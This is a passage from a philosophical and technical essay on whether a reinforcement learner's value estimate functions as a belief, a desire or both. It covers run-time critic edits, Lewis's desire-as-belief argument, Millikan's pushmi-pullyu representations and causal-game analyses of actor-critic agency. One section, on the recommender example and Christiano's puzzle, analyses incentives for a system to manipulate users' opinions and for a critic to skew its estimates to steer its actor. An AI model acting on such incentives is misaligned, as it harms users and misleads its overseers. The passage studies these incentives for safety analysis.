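Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, made a version of Sripada's point to Byrnes in comments on an earlier post. Byrnes had warned that an agent's value function might differ from its reward function. Demski replied that it ought to differ. If an agent receives reward for being high up, the top of a slide brings a high reward but has a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. The value function should match the solution to the Bellman equation, which sets the value of each state equal to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Given a reward function and a model of the world, a value function is right or wrong by that standard, as a prediction is.

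Byrnes admitted that he had carelessly switched between different cases. Someone may put on their shoes while picturing the candy they will eat ten minutes later, so that the brain is scoring an imagined future. After many trips to the shop, the same person may put on their shoes without picturing anything, because the brain has learned that good things follow. Byrnes had mostly been thinking of the first case. In that case, he said, the value function plays roughly the role of a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and reward is like an outside process that occasionally edits it. But he agreed to compare the value function with the expected sum of future rewards rather than with the reward function.

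Demski then brought the two positions closer by saying he had come to think of Byrnes's value function as expected utility in the sense of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, whose decision theory assigns a desirability to any event. The value of a situation is then the expected utility of ending up in it, and there is no need to assume a separate underlying utility function. Demski suggested that a value function is well aligned if its predictions of the values of events are reliably good and never catastrophically bad.

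Byrnes was not sure that accuracy was the right test. Developers could build an agent that does nothing whenever every available action scores below zero. If it gave every catastrophic action a negative score, it might be safe even if its values were otherwise very odd. Byrnes was concerned with what the scores would make the agent do, whereas Demski was concerned with whether they were correct. Under the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, one number can be assessed in both ways.

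### Desirability as an average

In Jeffrey's theory, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief*, the desirability of a proposition A is a weighted average over the ways in which A might come true:

Des(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ|A) Des(A and Sᵢ).

The Sᵢ are the possible circumstances, and P(Sᵢ|A) is the probability of each one if A is true. Suppose someone is considering a picnic. A dry picnic has a desirability of 10, a wet one has a desirability of −5, and the chance of rain is 30%. The desirability of the picnic is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. A trip to the cinema has a desirability of 4, so the person prefers the picnic.

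If the forecast changes to a 60% chance of rain, the picnic's desirability drops to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1, and the person chooses the cinema. If instead the forecast stays at 30% but the person comes to loathe wet picnics, so that their desirability falls to −20, the picnic's desirability is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20), which is also 1. This change in desire has the same effect on the total and on the choice as the earlier change in belief.

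The total measures how much the person wants the picnic, and it is also an expectation that changes with evidence. A learner that stores only the total, such as one that uses a table of value estimates, keeps no record of where each part came from. This may be why both descriptions of a value estimate, as a want and as a prediction, are easy to defend.

Going down a level, to the desirability of a wet picnic, does not separate them, because that is also an average, over light showers and thunderstorms, and each of those divides further. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the averaging need not reach a bottom layer of pure wants, which is what Demski meant by doing without a utility function. The theory does require desires to be coherent, so the picnic's desirability must equal the average of its cases. The desires that Byrnes's demon leaves behind often fail that requirement, so Demski's reading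 fits an idealised version of the agent better than the one Byrnes describes.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers combines the two roles on psychological grounds. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he argues that to desire something is to represent it with some degree of pleasure built in, and that this pleasure carries information about how good the thing is for the organism. A desire can therefore be correct or incorrect, as on de Font-Reaulx's theory. It contributes to a calculation of expected value, and only the resulting intention has the direction of fit that philosophers usually assign to desires, though he makes an exception for the automatic urge to act that accompanies a desire. On this account, a critic whose output never reaches an intention would do only half the job of a desire.

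### Lewis against desire as belief

David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) against the view that desiring something is just believing that it would be good, which goes further than saying that a desire can be an average of predictions. He was defending the view, associated with David Hume, that only desires move people to act and beliefs merely guide them. His opponent gives the example of a university department choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. You would enjoy having Neiss as a colleague and want nothing to do with Meane, but you vote for Meane because you believe that this appointment would be good, so your belief seems to have moved you against your desire.

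Lewis first replies that some desires are cold. You also want to hire the best candidate, and that desire can move you without any enthusiasm. Lewis therefore uses "desire" nearly as broadly as Byrnes does. Lewis then challenges a precise version of the opposing view, which holds that a rational person desires A exactly to the degree that they believe A would be good.

Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and let G be the proposition that Meane's getting it would be good. In the simplest case, good things have a value of 1 and everything else has a value of 0. The thesis is that Des(A) = P(G), whatever evidence you have. Lewis also assumes that learning A is true does not change how desirable A is, because its desirability was already calculated on the supposition that A is true. This assumption has since been called Invariance. Together, the thesis and Invariance imply that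 P(G) = P(G|A), so whether Meane gets the job must be statistically independent of whether it would be good, and must remain so after any new evidence.

Ordinary evidence destroys that independence. Suppose A and G are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, so their four possible combinations each have a probability of 1/4. A reliable colleague then tells you that at least one of them is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves three equally likely ones. G is true in two of the three, so P(G) = 2/3. A is also true in two, and G is true in only one of those, so P(G|A) = 1/2. Under the thesis, your desire for Meane's appointment is then 2/3, but falls to 1/2 once you learn that Meane has got the job, even though learning this was not supposed to change it.

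Bradley and Stefánsson show in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that Invariance conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis used. In that formulation, anything already certain has a desirability of 0, so learning A should change A's desirability to 0. Rejecting Invariance does little to help the simple thesis, because they also refute, without assuming Invariance, every version that allows only two levels of goodness.

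A value function escapes Lewis's proof for a different reason. It is a conditional expectation, so if the return is always 1 or 0, V(s) is the probability of success given s. The matching thesis about desire is Des(A) = P(G|A), which conditions on A from the start. In the example, this probability starts at 1/2 and stays there after the colleague speaks and after you learn that Meane has the job, so no contradiction arises.

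Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, defends a more general thesis, on which the strength of a rational person's desire for something matches its expected goodness. This thesis is consistent with decision theory, and both Humeans and their opponents can accept it. If we replace "goodness" with "return", the thesis describes an agent whose desires are given by its value function.

Lewis discussed the conditional version in *Desire as Belief II* (1996), under the name "Desire by Necessity". He did not think the same proof refuted it, but he objected that it is the wrong kind of opposition to Hume. The equation holds because this version fixes in advance which complete outcomes are good and has every rational agent desire them. Beliefs then only settle how likely A is to lead to one of those outcomes. The agent still has a basic desire that its beliefs serve, and the only new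 claim is that it could not have lacked that desire.

Later work has not settled whether even the conditional version is tenable. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, identifies it with Broome's thesis and proves that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson find versions based on expected goodness consistent if claims about what is good can change their content. Hájek and Pettit make the related suggestion that a thing's goodness may depend partly on the agent's state of mind. Value functions already have a similar feature, since the true value of a state depends on the agent's policy.

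So Lewis's proof does not prevent a value estimate from being both a belief and a desire, but his complaint about the conditional version still applies. If an expected return counts as a desire because it estimates how much of something good is coming, then the agent must already want return, since the estimate alone cannot make the agent want it. Sripada can accept this because he places the agent's aims in the reward function. Byrnes holds that a planner need not want reward, so he needs a different reason to count the 10 points attached to the party as a desire, namely that they affect how the agent compares its plans. On his view, an identical number that no planner used would not be a desire.

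## The view that the role depends on how the estimate reaches action

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. For *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), researchers trained an agent that solved close to 60% of levels. From its play, they recorded 100 million positions with the return that followed each one, and trained a separate network to predict the return from the position. At that point, the network only predicted how well one mediocre player would do. They then used it in a search procedure that looked ahead from the current position, used the network to score the positions it reached, and made the move with the highest score. The network's scores now determined which box was pushed, although the network itself had not changed.

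On the third view, this is enough to change the estimate's role. The view extends Byrnes's point about planners to agents of any design. It holds that the role depends on which part of the agent uses the estimate and what happens next, and that an estimate may be both a belief and a desire.

### Editing the estimate at run time

This suggests testing the agent by pausing it just before it chooses an action, editing only its value estimate, and seeing whether it chooses differently. No training follows the edit, so any effect must come from the way the agent uses the estimate at run time.

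In the first case, an actor uses its critic only as a baseline. Raising the critic's estimate for the tone from 0.45 to 100 does not change how often the actor stays, because the actor does not use that estimate to select actions.

The result is the same for an actor trained by gradients through its critic, but the critic has much more influence on what this actor learns. The standard example is DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), an algorithm for actions that vary continuously, such as the torque on a robot's joint. An agent cannot list every possible torque and compare their scores. Instead, the actor outputs a single action μ(s) for each state, and the critic estimates Q for that state and action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) gives the direction in which training moves the actor's parameters:

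∇J ≈ average over states of ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s), at a = μ(s).

The actor's update combines the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the critic's estimate with how the actor's parameters affect its action. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes training the actor to minimise −Q(s, μ(s)), which pushes it towards whatever action the critic scores highest.

Suppose one parameter sets the torque, a, which is currently 2, and the critic's estimate is 1 − (a − 3)², which peaks at a torque of 3. The slope at 2 is 2, so with a step size of 0.1 the torque rises to 2.2. Someone then edits the critic so that its estimate is 1 − a², which peaks at 0. The arm still applies a torque of 2.2 until training resumes. The slope is now −4.4, so the next step lowers the torque to 1.76. Further steps move it towards 0 unless new experience corrects the critic first.

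Reward appears in the DDPG critic's training target but not in the actor's update, so it affects the actor only through the critic. A baseline doesn't influence what an actor learns in this way. At run time, however, neither the DDPG critic nor a baseline is used to choose actions, so editing the critic then doesn't change the actor's behavior.

The result is different for an agent that chooses greedily among Q-values. The usual example is DQN (Deep Q-Network), which learned to play Atari video games. The philosopher Patrick Butlin notes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that DQN acts by maximising its current Q estimate. In the tone example, staying has an estimate of 0.9 and leaving has 0. Raising the estimate for leaving to 2 makes the agent leave immediately. Raising it only to 0.5, or adding 100 to both estimates, doesn't change the agent's choice to stay, because that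 choice depends only on which estimate is higher.

MuZero chooses its moves by search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned these games without knowing their rules. Before each move, MuZero simulates sequences of actions. For each simulated step, its learned model predicts the immediate reward, the next situation, that situation's value and the likely next moves. The search adds the rewards predicted along a path to the discounted value estimate at its end and passes the total back to the first move. The search visits moves with high totals more often, and the agent tends to play the most visited move. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari.

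Suppose one path brings a predicted reward of 0.5 and then leads to a position valued at 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86. A second path brings no predicted reward and leads to a position valued at 0.9, for a total of 0.81. If someone raises that 0.9 to 1, the second total becomes 0.9 and the search switches to the second path. Raising the predicted reward on that path would have the same effect, so anyone who calls MuZero's value estimate a desire on this evidence should call its reward predictions desires too.

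| Design | Action after an edit at run time | If training then resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Actor with the critic as a baseline | No change | Noisier updates with the same average, if they use the whole return |
| Actor trained by gradients through the critic (DDPG) | No change | The actor moves towards actions that the edited critic scores higher |
| Greedy choice over Q-values (DQN) | Changes at once if a different action now scores highest | New experience gradually corrects the edit |
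| Search that scores positions by value (MuZero) | Can change at once if the edit is large enough to redirect the search | The search also passes the edit's effects on to the policy |

Agents in all four designs learn their estimates by correcting errors in predicted return, so the learning method cannot explain the differences in the table.

A system can also change rows depending on how it uses search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, built versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes. One version used search only to compute training targets for the policy, and acted from the policy alone. As with DDPG, editing its value estimate at run time would not change its actions. With a random policy scored as 0% and full MuZero as 100%, this version had a median score of 68.5%. A version that also acted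 from the policy alone, but looked only one step ahead when computing its targets, scored 46.7%. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning helps most during learning. So even in an agent that passes the run-time test, much of the value estimate's effect on action may come through training.

### Putting a discarded critic back to work

In *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), Liu, Cohen and colleagues kept the critic from a language model's PPO training and used it to guide the model's writing. In one task, the model had to continue a gloomy sentence in a positive way. After "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", the policy's most likely next word was "bad", which led to a negative continuation. With the same policy and a search guided by the critic, the most likely next word became "person", and the continuation was positive.

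The search examines possible next tokens many times before writing one. Each time, it picks the token with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)).

Q comes from the critic's estimates, p is the policy's probability for the token, and c is a constant. N(s) counts visits to the text so far, and N(s′) counts visits to the text with that token added. Suppose c is 1 and the text so far has had 16 visits. "Bad" has a probability of 0.6, 9 visits and a Q of 0.2, so it scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/10 = 0.44. "Person" has a probability of 0.1, 3 visits and a Q of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 4/4 = 0.6, and the search examines it next. If its Q were 0.3, it would score 0.4 and the search would return to "bad". The system chooses which token to write based on how many visits each has received by the end.

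Across the test prompts, the search raised the rate of positive continuations by 34 percentage points over ordinary sampling from the same policy. When the task was to write negative continuations, the rate rose by 26 points.

Search also adds lookahead, so this did not test the estimate alone. But the details support the idea that how the estimate reaches action matters. When Liu and colleagues instead sampled 50 continuations from the policy and let the critic pick one, success improved only marginally or not at all. The search also had to be modified to work well. The standard method gives untried tokens a Q of 0, but the critic's estimates could be in the tens, so the first token tried could look far better than untried ones. The search then tended to settle for the policy's first choice, and the critic had little effect. Starting untried tokens at the critic's estimate for the text so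 far fixed this.

If the third view is right, the critic changed from a forecast into something like a desire even though its weights stayed the same. Similarly, in Anscombe's shopping list example, the same piece of paper is an instruction to a shopper and a record to a detective.

### Representations that describe and direct

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from that list and argues that some representations are both descriptive and directive. A representation is descriptive if it has to be true for its user's response to succeed, and directive if its function is to guide its user into making it true. Millikan calls the representations that do both pushmi-pullyus, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

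Millikan's clearest example is a hen's food call, which describes where food is and directs the chicks to come and eat. The call produces the movement directly. Presumably, no chick infers that it should go from a belief that food is nearby and a desire to eat. Millikan considers such representations more primitive than beliefs and desires, because pure descriptions and pure goals are useless without each other.

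A greedy agent's Q estimate fits this pattern well. The 0.9 for staying at the tone describes the return that follows staying, and it also makes the agent stay, without combining with any stored goal. In MuZero, by contrast, the value of a position does not determine how to reach it, so the search has to combine that value with the model's predictions about where each move leads. This is closer to the ordinary division between desires and beliefs, with the value estimate as the desire and the predictions as the beliefs.

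*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* restates the distinction in terms of a producer, which makes the representation, and a consumer, which uses it. If the representation is descriptive, the producer's job is to make it match the world so that the consumer can do its task. If it is directive, the consumer's job is to make the world match it. The producers in the four designs are much alike, since each learns by correcting its predictions. The consumers are an update rule, a rule for picking the highest number, and a search.

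However, Millikan's theory can disagree with the run-time test because she defines function by history. Roughly, a thing's function is whatever past effect explains why things of its kind persist. If engineers connected a critic to a search this morning, it would affect actions at once but have no record of guiding them. It is unclear whether guiding action would be its function yet, unless the engineers' purposes are enough to make it so.

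The pushmi-pullyu category may also be too broad. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyus, the core assumptions of theories like Millikan's imply that all representations are. The label would then fit both a PPO critic and a Q estimate, so it could not distinguish them.

### Commands and evaluations

A state can move an agent without being a command. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) compares two theories of valence, the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of feelings. On one theory, valence is a command about an experience, either "more of this!" or "less of this!" On the other, which he defends and relies on in his account of desire, valence represents how good or bad something is and motivates action indirectly, through decisions.

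Carruthers argues that valence affects decisions because it carries information about value. Defenders of the command theory must therefore accept at least a pushmi-pullyu version, in which valence is both a description and a command. He then argues that the command part is unnecessary and that including it leads to wrong predictions. If the horror people feel at a gruesome accident were a command to have less of that experience, they should look away, but many stare. That is easier to explain if the feeling represents the scene as bad, since bad things are worth knowing about.

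He also concedes that decisions alone do not favour either theory. A decision could be a competition between representations of value or between commands of different strengths. The greedy agent's 0.9 and 0 at the tone could likewise be two evaluations, with a rule that picks the better option, or two commands, with a rule that executes the stronger. The run-time test gives the same result either way.

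### Butlin on reasons and valenced states

Butlin argues that reinforcement learners are agents, whereas an image classifier trained on labelled examples is not. A reinforcement learner's outputs affect its later inputs, and it can learn to choose an action that brings no immediate reward because it leads to a state where more reward is available. This applies to all four designs in the table. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, further argues that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can act for reasons. MuZero searches this way, but DQN has no model to search with, so the argument does not extend to it, even though editing its estimates changes its actions at once.

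A 2026 talk by Butlin, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, applies a similar distinction to individual states. On Butlin's account, a valenced state must track how good or bad something is and motivate a response that implies an evaluation, such as pursuing a situation or avoiding it. If past conditioning simply makes someone turn left at a junction, the turn implies no evaluation of the junction. Butlin adds, more tentatively, that the state should feed into further processing instead of causing actions directly. A valenced experience must also be conscious, which is a separate question.

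By these standards, the value network in AlphaGo, an earlier program that plays Go, is a candidate. During play, it evaluates possible future positions and makes the program more likely to choose moves that lead to good ones, without needing reward or learning. Butlin considers DQN's action values "more like feelings of motivation", because they are the end product of evaluating actions and do not feed into further thought. So two designs that pass the run-time test may contain different kinds of state, one closer to finding a prospect good and the other closer to an urge.

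Butlin also allows a state to meet the motivation condition by causing a learning update, for example one that makes the agent more likely to repeat an action. A critic could do this during training even if it never affects the current action. On this account, a critic that fails the run-time test may still evaluate something during training. The test is more decisive once training has ended, because a critic that fails it then can affect neither current nor future actions.

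### Beliefs also change actions

Influencing action is not enough to make something a desire. Someone who learns that it will rain takes an umbrella because their beliefs have changed. Similarly, in MuZero, changing the model's prediction of where a move leads can alter the agent's choice as quickly as changing a value estimate can.

A defender of the third view can point to the direction of the effect. Suppose MuZero values position X at 0.8 and position Y at 0.2. Editing the model so that a move leads to X instead of Y makes the move more attractive. If the values were swapped, the same edit would make the move less attractive. The effect of changing a prediction therefore depends on what the agent values, whereas raising the value of the position a move leads to makes the move more attractive whatever the position is.

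This distinguishes a value estimate from a belief about the weather, but not from a belief about how much an option will provide of something the agent already wants. Someone who cares only about money becomes keener on a job when they come to believe it pays more, and a greedy agent responds to estimates of return in the same way. The person's desire for money could change while their belief about pay stayed the same. Similarly, the agent's rule of picking the action with the highest estimate could change while the estimates stayed the same. If someone reversed the rule so that the agent picked the lowest, raising an action's estimate would make the agent less likely to choose it.

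The run-time test cannot settle whether this rule is a desire for return or only the mechanism through which the agent's desires work, because the agent would act the same way in either case. People disagree in the same way about AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor. In the forum exchange *I was under the impression that PPO was a recently invented algorithm*, one participant mocks the claim that reward is not the optimization target for ignoring exceptions such as AlphaZero. The reply is that reward is still not AlphaZero's target, even though its evaluator learns from a reward signal and improves through search. Both sides could accept that editing the evaluator would change the program's moves.

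The test is therefore better at ruling out desires than at establishing them. On a theory that ties desire to action, an estimate that cannot affect any choice is hard to call a desire. If an estimate can affect choices, the direction of its effect gives some reason to call it a desire, but there is still good reason to call the greedy agent's estimate a belief as well.

### What a frozen actor may still contain

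Another objection is that the test may edit the wrong number, because a trained actor may still choose its actions using its own value estimate.

MuZero shows why this is plausible. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search to a single simulation, so that the policy network alone chose the moves, MuZero still played Atari well. They suggest that the policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". The policy may itself have learned to compute something like value, or it may have learned which moves to make without representing what made them good, as a person does with a habit.

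An actor can itself contain a plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network had an internal plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. Its training was model-free, so it was given neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. Its policy and value outputs are both computed from the same hidden state, so removing the value output would leave the plan intact.

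In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to channels, each of which is a grid of activations laid over the board. High activation at a square means a box there will move in that channel's direction. Erasing what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. By editing the box-movement channels, the researchers could make the agent take a different action of their choosing about 86% of the time.

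Some of this planning resembles evaluation, but the activations represent where boxes will go and do not estimate the reward for getting them there. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread backwards along a path and erase its last few steps so that another path can emerge. Stronger paths suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. The activations are closer to intentions than to reward estimates, and Millikan suggests that intentions are pushmi-pullyus because they both direct a person's actions and describe the person's future.

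The Sokoban results therefore show that a model-free actor can contain more than a set of habits, but they do not show that it contains a value estimate. To apply the test to a frozen actor, researchers would need to find an internal quantity that tracks expected return, change it, and see whether the agent moves towards whatever the edit made look better. If it did, the "no change" results in the table would hold for the critic's output but not for the actor's own estimate.

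## The view that only the whole system pursues reward

The fourth view is that a system with an actor and a critic pursues reward as a whole, though neither part does so alone. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic towards accurate estimates. Similarly, a company can pursue profit even if its salespeople care only about commission and its accountants only about accurate books.

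*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the most precise version of this idea. Roughly, it counts a system as an agent if the system would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A firm is an agent because it would change its prices if customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

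### Two levers

Kenton and colleagues model the actor and the critic as players in a causal game, a framework that Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) set out in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. A causal game is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some of its variables are decisions, whose rules the players choose. Others are utilities, the numbers that players' choices maximise. The remaining variables follow the fixed rules of the environment. A utility need not correspond to anything represented inside the player.

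Suppose that the left lever opens a drawer with one coin in it, the right lever opens a drawer with three, and the reward is the number of coins. The actor chooses a lever A, which determines the state S (which drawer is open), and the state determines the reward R. The critic outputs an estimate Q for each lever. The two utilities are

actor: Y = Q(A)
critic: W = −(R − Y)².

The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the lever it pulls. The critic's utility is 0 when that estimate matches the reward and negative otherwise.

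An accurate critic outputs 1 for the left lever and 3 for the right, so the actor pulls the right lever. Someone then swaps the coins between the levers.

| Situation | Estimates (left, right) | Lever pulled | Actor's utility | Critic's utility | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 1, 3 | Right | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| After the swap, same critic | 1, 3 | Right | 3 | −4 | 1 |
| After the critic relearns both levers | 3, 1 | Left | 3 | 0 | 3 |

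With the critic fixed, the actor would keep pulling the right lever however long it trained. The actor's utility is still 3, although the reward has dropped to 1. The critic's utility falls because its estimate is wrong, not because the system earns less. It would return to 0 if the critic correctly predicted one coin, even if the actor kept collecting only one coin forever. Neither player has reward as its utility, but once the critic relearns, the actor switches levers and the pair collects three coins again.

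Swapping the coins and letting training continue shows what the system adapts to. Editing an estimate at run time is a different experiment, because the edit comes after the policies are in place. Hammond and colleagues distinguish changes made before the players choose their policies, which the players can adapt to, from changes made afterwards, which they cannot.

### Christiano's puzzle

Researchers use diagrams like this to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive, which exists when a decision can affect the system's utility by influencing some variable. The paper proves that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. For example, a recommender system chooses posts, the posts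 affect a user's opinions, and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. If clicks are the utility, the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions.

Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of this method in a private communication in 2019. One apparently reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system treats the critic as the only decision-maker and the actor as part of the environment. The critic's estimates then affect its utility only through the prediction. Neither the drawer nor the coins is on that path, so the diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward. But the system influences both, since after each swap and retraining it opens whichever drawer holds three coins.

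Treating the actor as the only decision-maker doesn't help, because its choice affects Y directly, not through the state or the reward. Adding an arrow from the critic's estimates to the lever doesn't help either. It would put the drawer and the coins on the path, but it would give the critic the wrong incentive. Suppose the left lever always pays 1 and the right lever pays 0 or 6 with equal probability. The best prediction for the right lever is 3, which is always off by 3, so the critic's utility is −9. For the left lever, its utility can be 0. A critic that exploited its influence over the actor would rate the right lever below 1 to make the actor choose the left, even though the right lever pays three times as much on average.

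Kenton and colleagues attribute the puzzle to a diagram that omits a decision-maker. The correct diagram has two, the actor and the critic, and the rule about paths applies only to diagrams with one. They say that an incentive concept for several decision-makers should capture the joint influence of actor and critic, but they leave others to develop it.

The same mistake can affect safety analyses. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, so that the user's opinions would no longer be on the path from the recommender's choices to its reward. Kenton and colleagues reply that if the model learns from past users' clicks, its predictions will change when people start reacting differently to posts, and the recommender will adapt to the new predictions. The click model then acts as a critic to the recommender's actor.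 Everitt and colleagues had specified a model that predicts what the user would click if their opinions had not changed, but the diagram alone does not show whether the designers used that kind of model.

### One agent at a coarser level

Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler diagram containing only the lever, the state and the reward, with a single player whose utility is the reward. This diagram shows the expected incentives to influence the state and the reward. They called it an accurate description with less detail, but gave no argument for that.

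The argument comes from *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which uses causal abstraction, a standard for deciding when a simple causal model is faithful to a more detailed one. The simple model is faithful if each permitted change to the detailed model gives the same probabilities, for the variables the simple model keeps, as the matching change to the simple model.

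Suppose that in the lever example the left lever pays x and the right lever pays y. In the detailed model, the critic's estimates are x and y, and the actor pulls the right lever exactly when the right lever's estimate is at least as high as the left's. In the simple model, a single agent compares the payoffs directly and pulls the right lever exactly when y ≥ x. Substituting x and y for the critic's estimates gives the actor the same rule, so the two models agree for every pair of payoffs and the description can omit the critic.

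Jørgensen and colleagues' version includes chance. Action a leads to state 1 with probability s(a) and to state 0 otherwise, and a reward of 1 follows with probability r₁ or r₀, depending on the state. The expected reward is

E[R | a] = s(a)r₁ + (1 − s(a))r₀.

The critic's estimates equal this quantity for each action, and the same substitution removes them. By Proposition 17, the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, and its single agent always chooses the best response for a utility equal to the reward.

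Players can fail this test even if they all have the same utility. Suppose that two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. By the best-response standard, these two players therefore do not count as one agent, although the actor and the critic do despite having different utilities.

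Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, and tried to predict how the results would shift when citizens' preferences changed. Under one voting scheme, modelling each country as an agent cut the prediction error by 95% compared with assuming no shift. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, modelling countries as agents increased the error by 9%.

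### What the proof assumes about training

Proposition 17 allows changes to the action, the state and the reward, but not to the critic. If someone fixes the critic's estimates at 1 and 3 and swaps the coins, the detailed model still predicts a pull of the right lever, while the simple model predicts a pull of the left. The result therefore applies only while the critic keeps adapting.

The proof also sets the critic's estimates to the correct values for both levers, but the critic's utility depends only on the estimate for the lever the actor pulls. Suppose the critic learns from experience after the swap, with a learning rate of 0.5. Its estimate for the right lever falls from 3 to 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, and so on toward 1, but never drops below the left lever's outdated estimate of 1. An actor that always pulls the lever with the higher estimate never tries the left lever, so the system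 never finds the three coins. To reach the last row of the table, the actor must sometimes pull the lever with the lower estimate.

The restriction to a single step also matters, because in a longer task the correct estimate for an action depends on what the actor does later. The best estimates then depend on the policy, and the best policy depends on the estimates. If the critic is accurate about every action in every state and the actor always takes the action with the highest value, the Bellman equation still implies that no other policy has a higher return. But Proposition 17 does not cover longer tasks, and real critics have errors that bootstrapping can pass on to the actor. Jørgensen and colleagues add that their models describe where learning settles but not how it gets there, and that some algorithms that train several agents at once cycle instead of settling.

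The view is also limited because it gives the actor the utility Y = Q(A). That utility fits an actor that learns only through its critic, as DDPG's does, or an agent that picks the highest Q-value, but not an actor that uses its critic as a baseline and learns from the whole return. If someone freezes the baseline critic after the swap, the actor still learns to pull the left lever, provided it sometimes tries it, because a baseline does not change the average update. In a causal game, such an actor's utility would be the reward itself. So the claim that neither part has reward as its utility holds for some actor-critic designs but not for others, including some used to train language models.

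### After training ends

Kenton and colleagues conclude from their definition that the training process is an agent, but that the frozen policy generally is not. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with its design process is one, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, most reinforcement learning policies would change only if developers retrained them.

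Jørgensen and colleagues prove a related result. If the parts that make up a supposed agent never adapt to changes elsewhere, then under a technical condition no valid coarser model can make them an agent, except in a trivial sense. (The trivial sense is that anything at all maximises a utility that never varies.)

The "whole system" that pursues reward must therefore include the training process. If developers delete the critic and freeze the actor, the actor may pull the right lever whatever reward it gives. Tom Everitt, a co-author, drew a related distinction in the comments on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which introduced the paper. He contrasted systems that inherit their agency from evolution, design or training with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

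A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify. It might pull the left lever as soon as it is told that someone has swapped the coins. Kenton and colleagues note that humans usually adapt when informed of such changes, and that telling them in ordinary language is enough. By that standard, the frozen model would seem to be an agent too. But if it pursues the coins when no training process is left to receive a reward, that is not evidence that it pursues reward.

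### One agent or two

The number of agents this method finds depends on which variables the modeller includes. In Kenton and colleagues' example of a thermometer built from a blueprint, the blueprint is the decision if the diagram includes it, and otherwise the thermometer is. In the forum comments, zac_kenton expected a model with a different level of detail to still contain some agent, but not necessarily the same number of agents.

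*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) considers this kind of dependence arbitrary, because the method finds an agent in a model that explicitly represents the rules governing each variable but not in essentially the same model when it doesn't represent them explicitly. It proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal, so some further principle must determine which descriptions are meaningful. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, objected in the forum comments that to apply the definition to a physical system, someone must first decide what counts as its policy, and there may be no correct answer.

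Causal abstraction supplies part of such a principle, because it rules out simple models that make wrong predictions. But it gives no way to choose between the models that pass, so an actor-critic system can be two agents at one level of detail and one agent at another. This makes it harder to defend the stronger half of the fourth view, that neither the value function nor the policy can want anything on its own. Kenton and colleagues' introduction describes actors and learners as "non-agentic components" of a larger agent, but in their causal game the actor and the critic each meet the definition of an agent and each have a utility. The critic's utility is accuracy, which fits the view that it only predicts, but the actor's utility is the critic's estimate. If having a utility in this sense is enough for wanting something, such an actor wants a high value estimate, whether or not any reward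 follows.

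## Quantities that agents predict without pursuing

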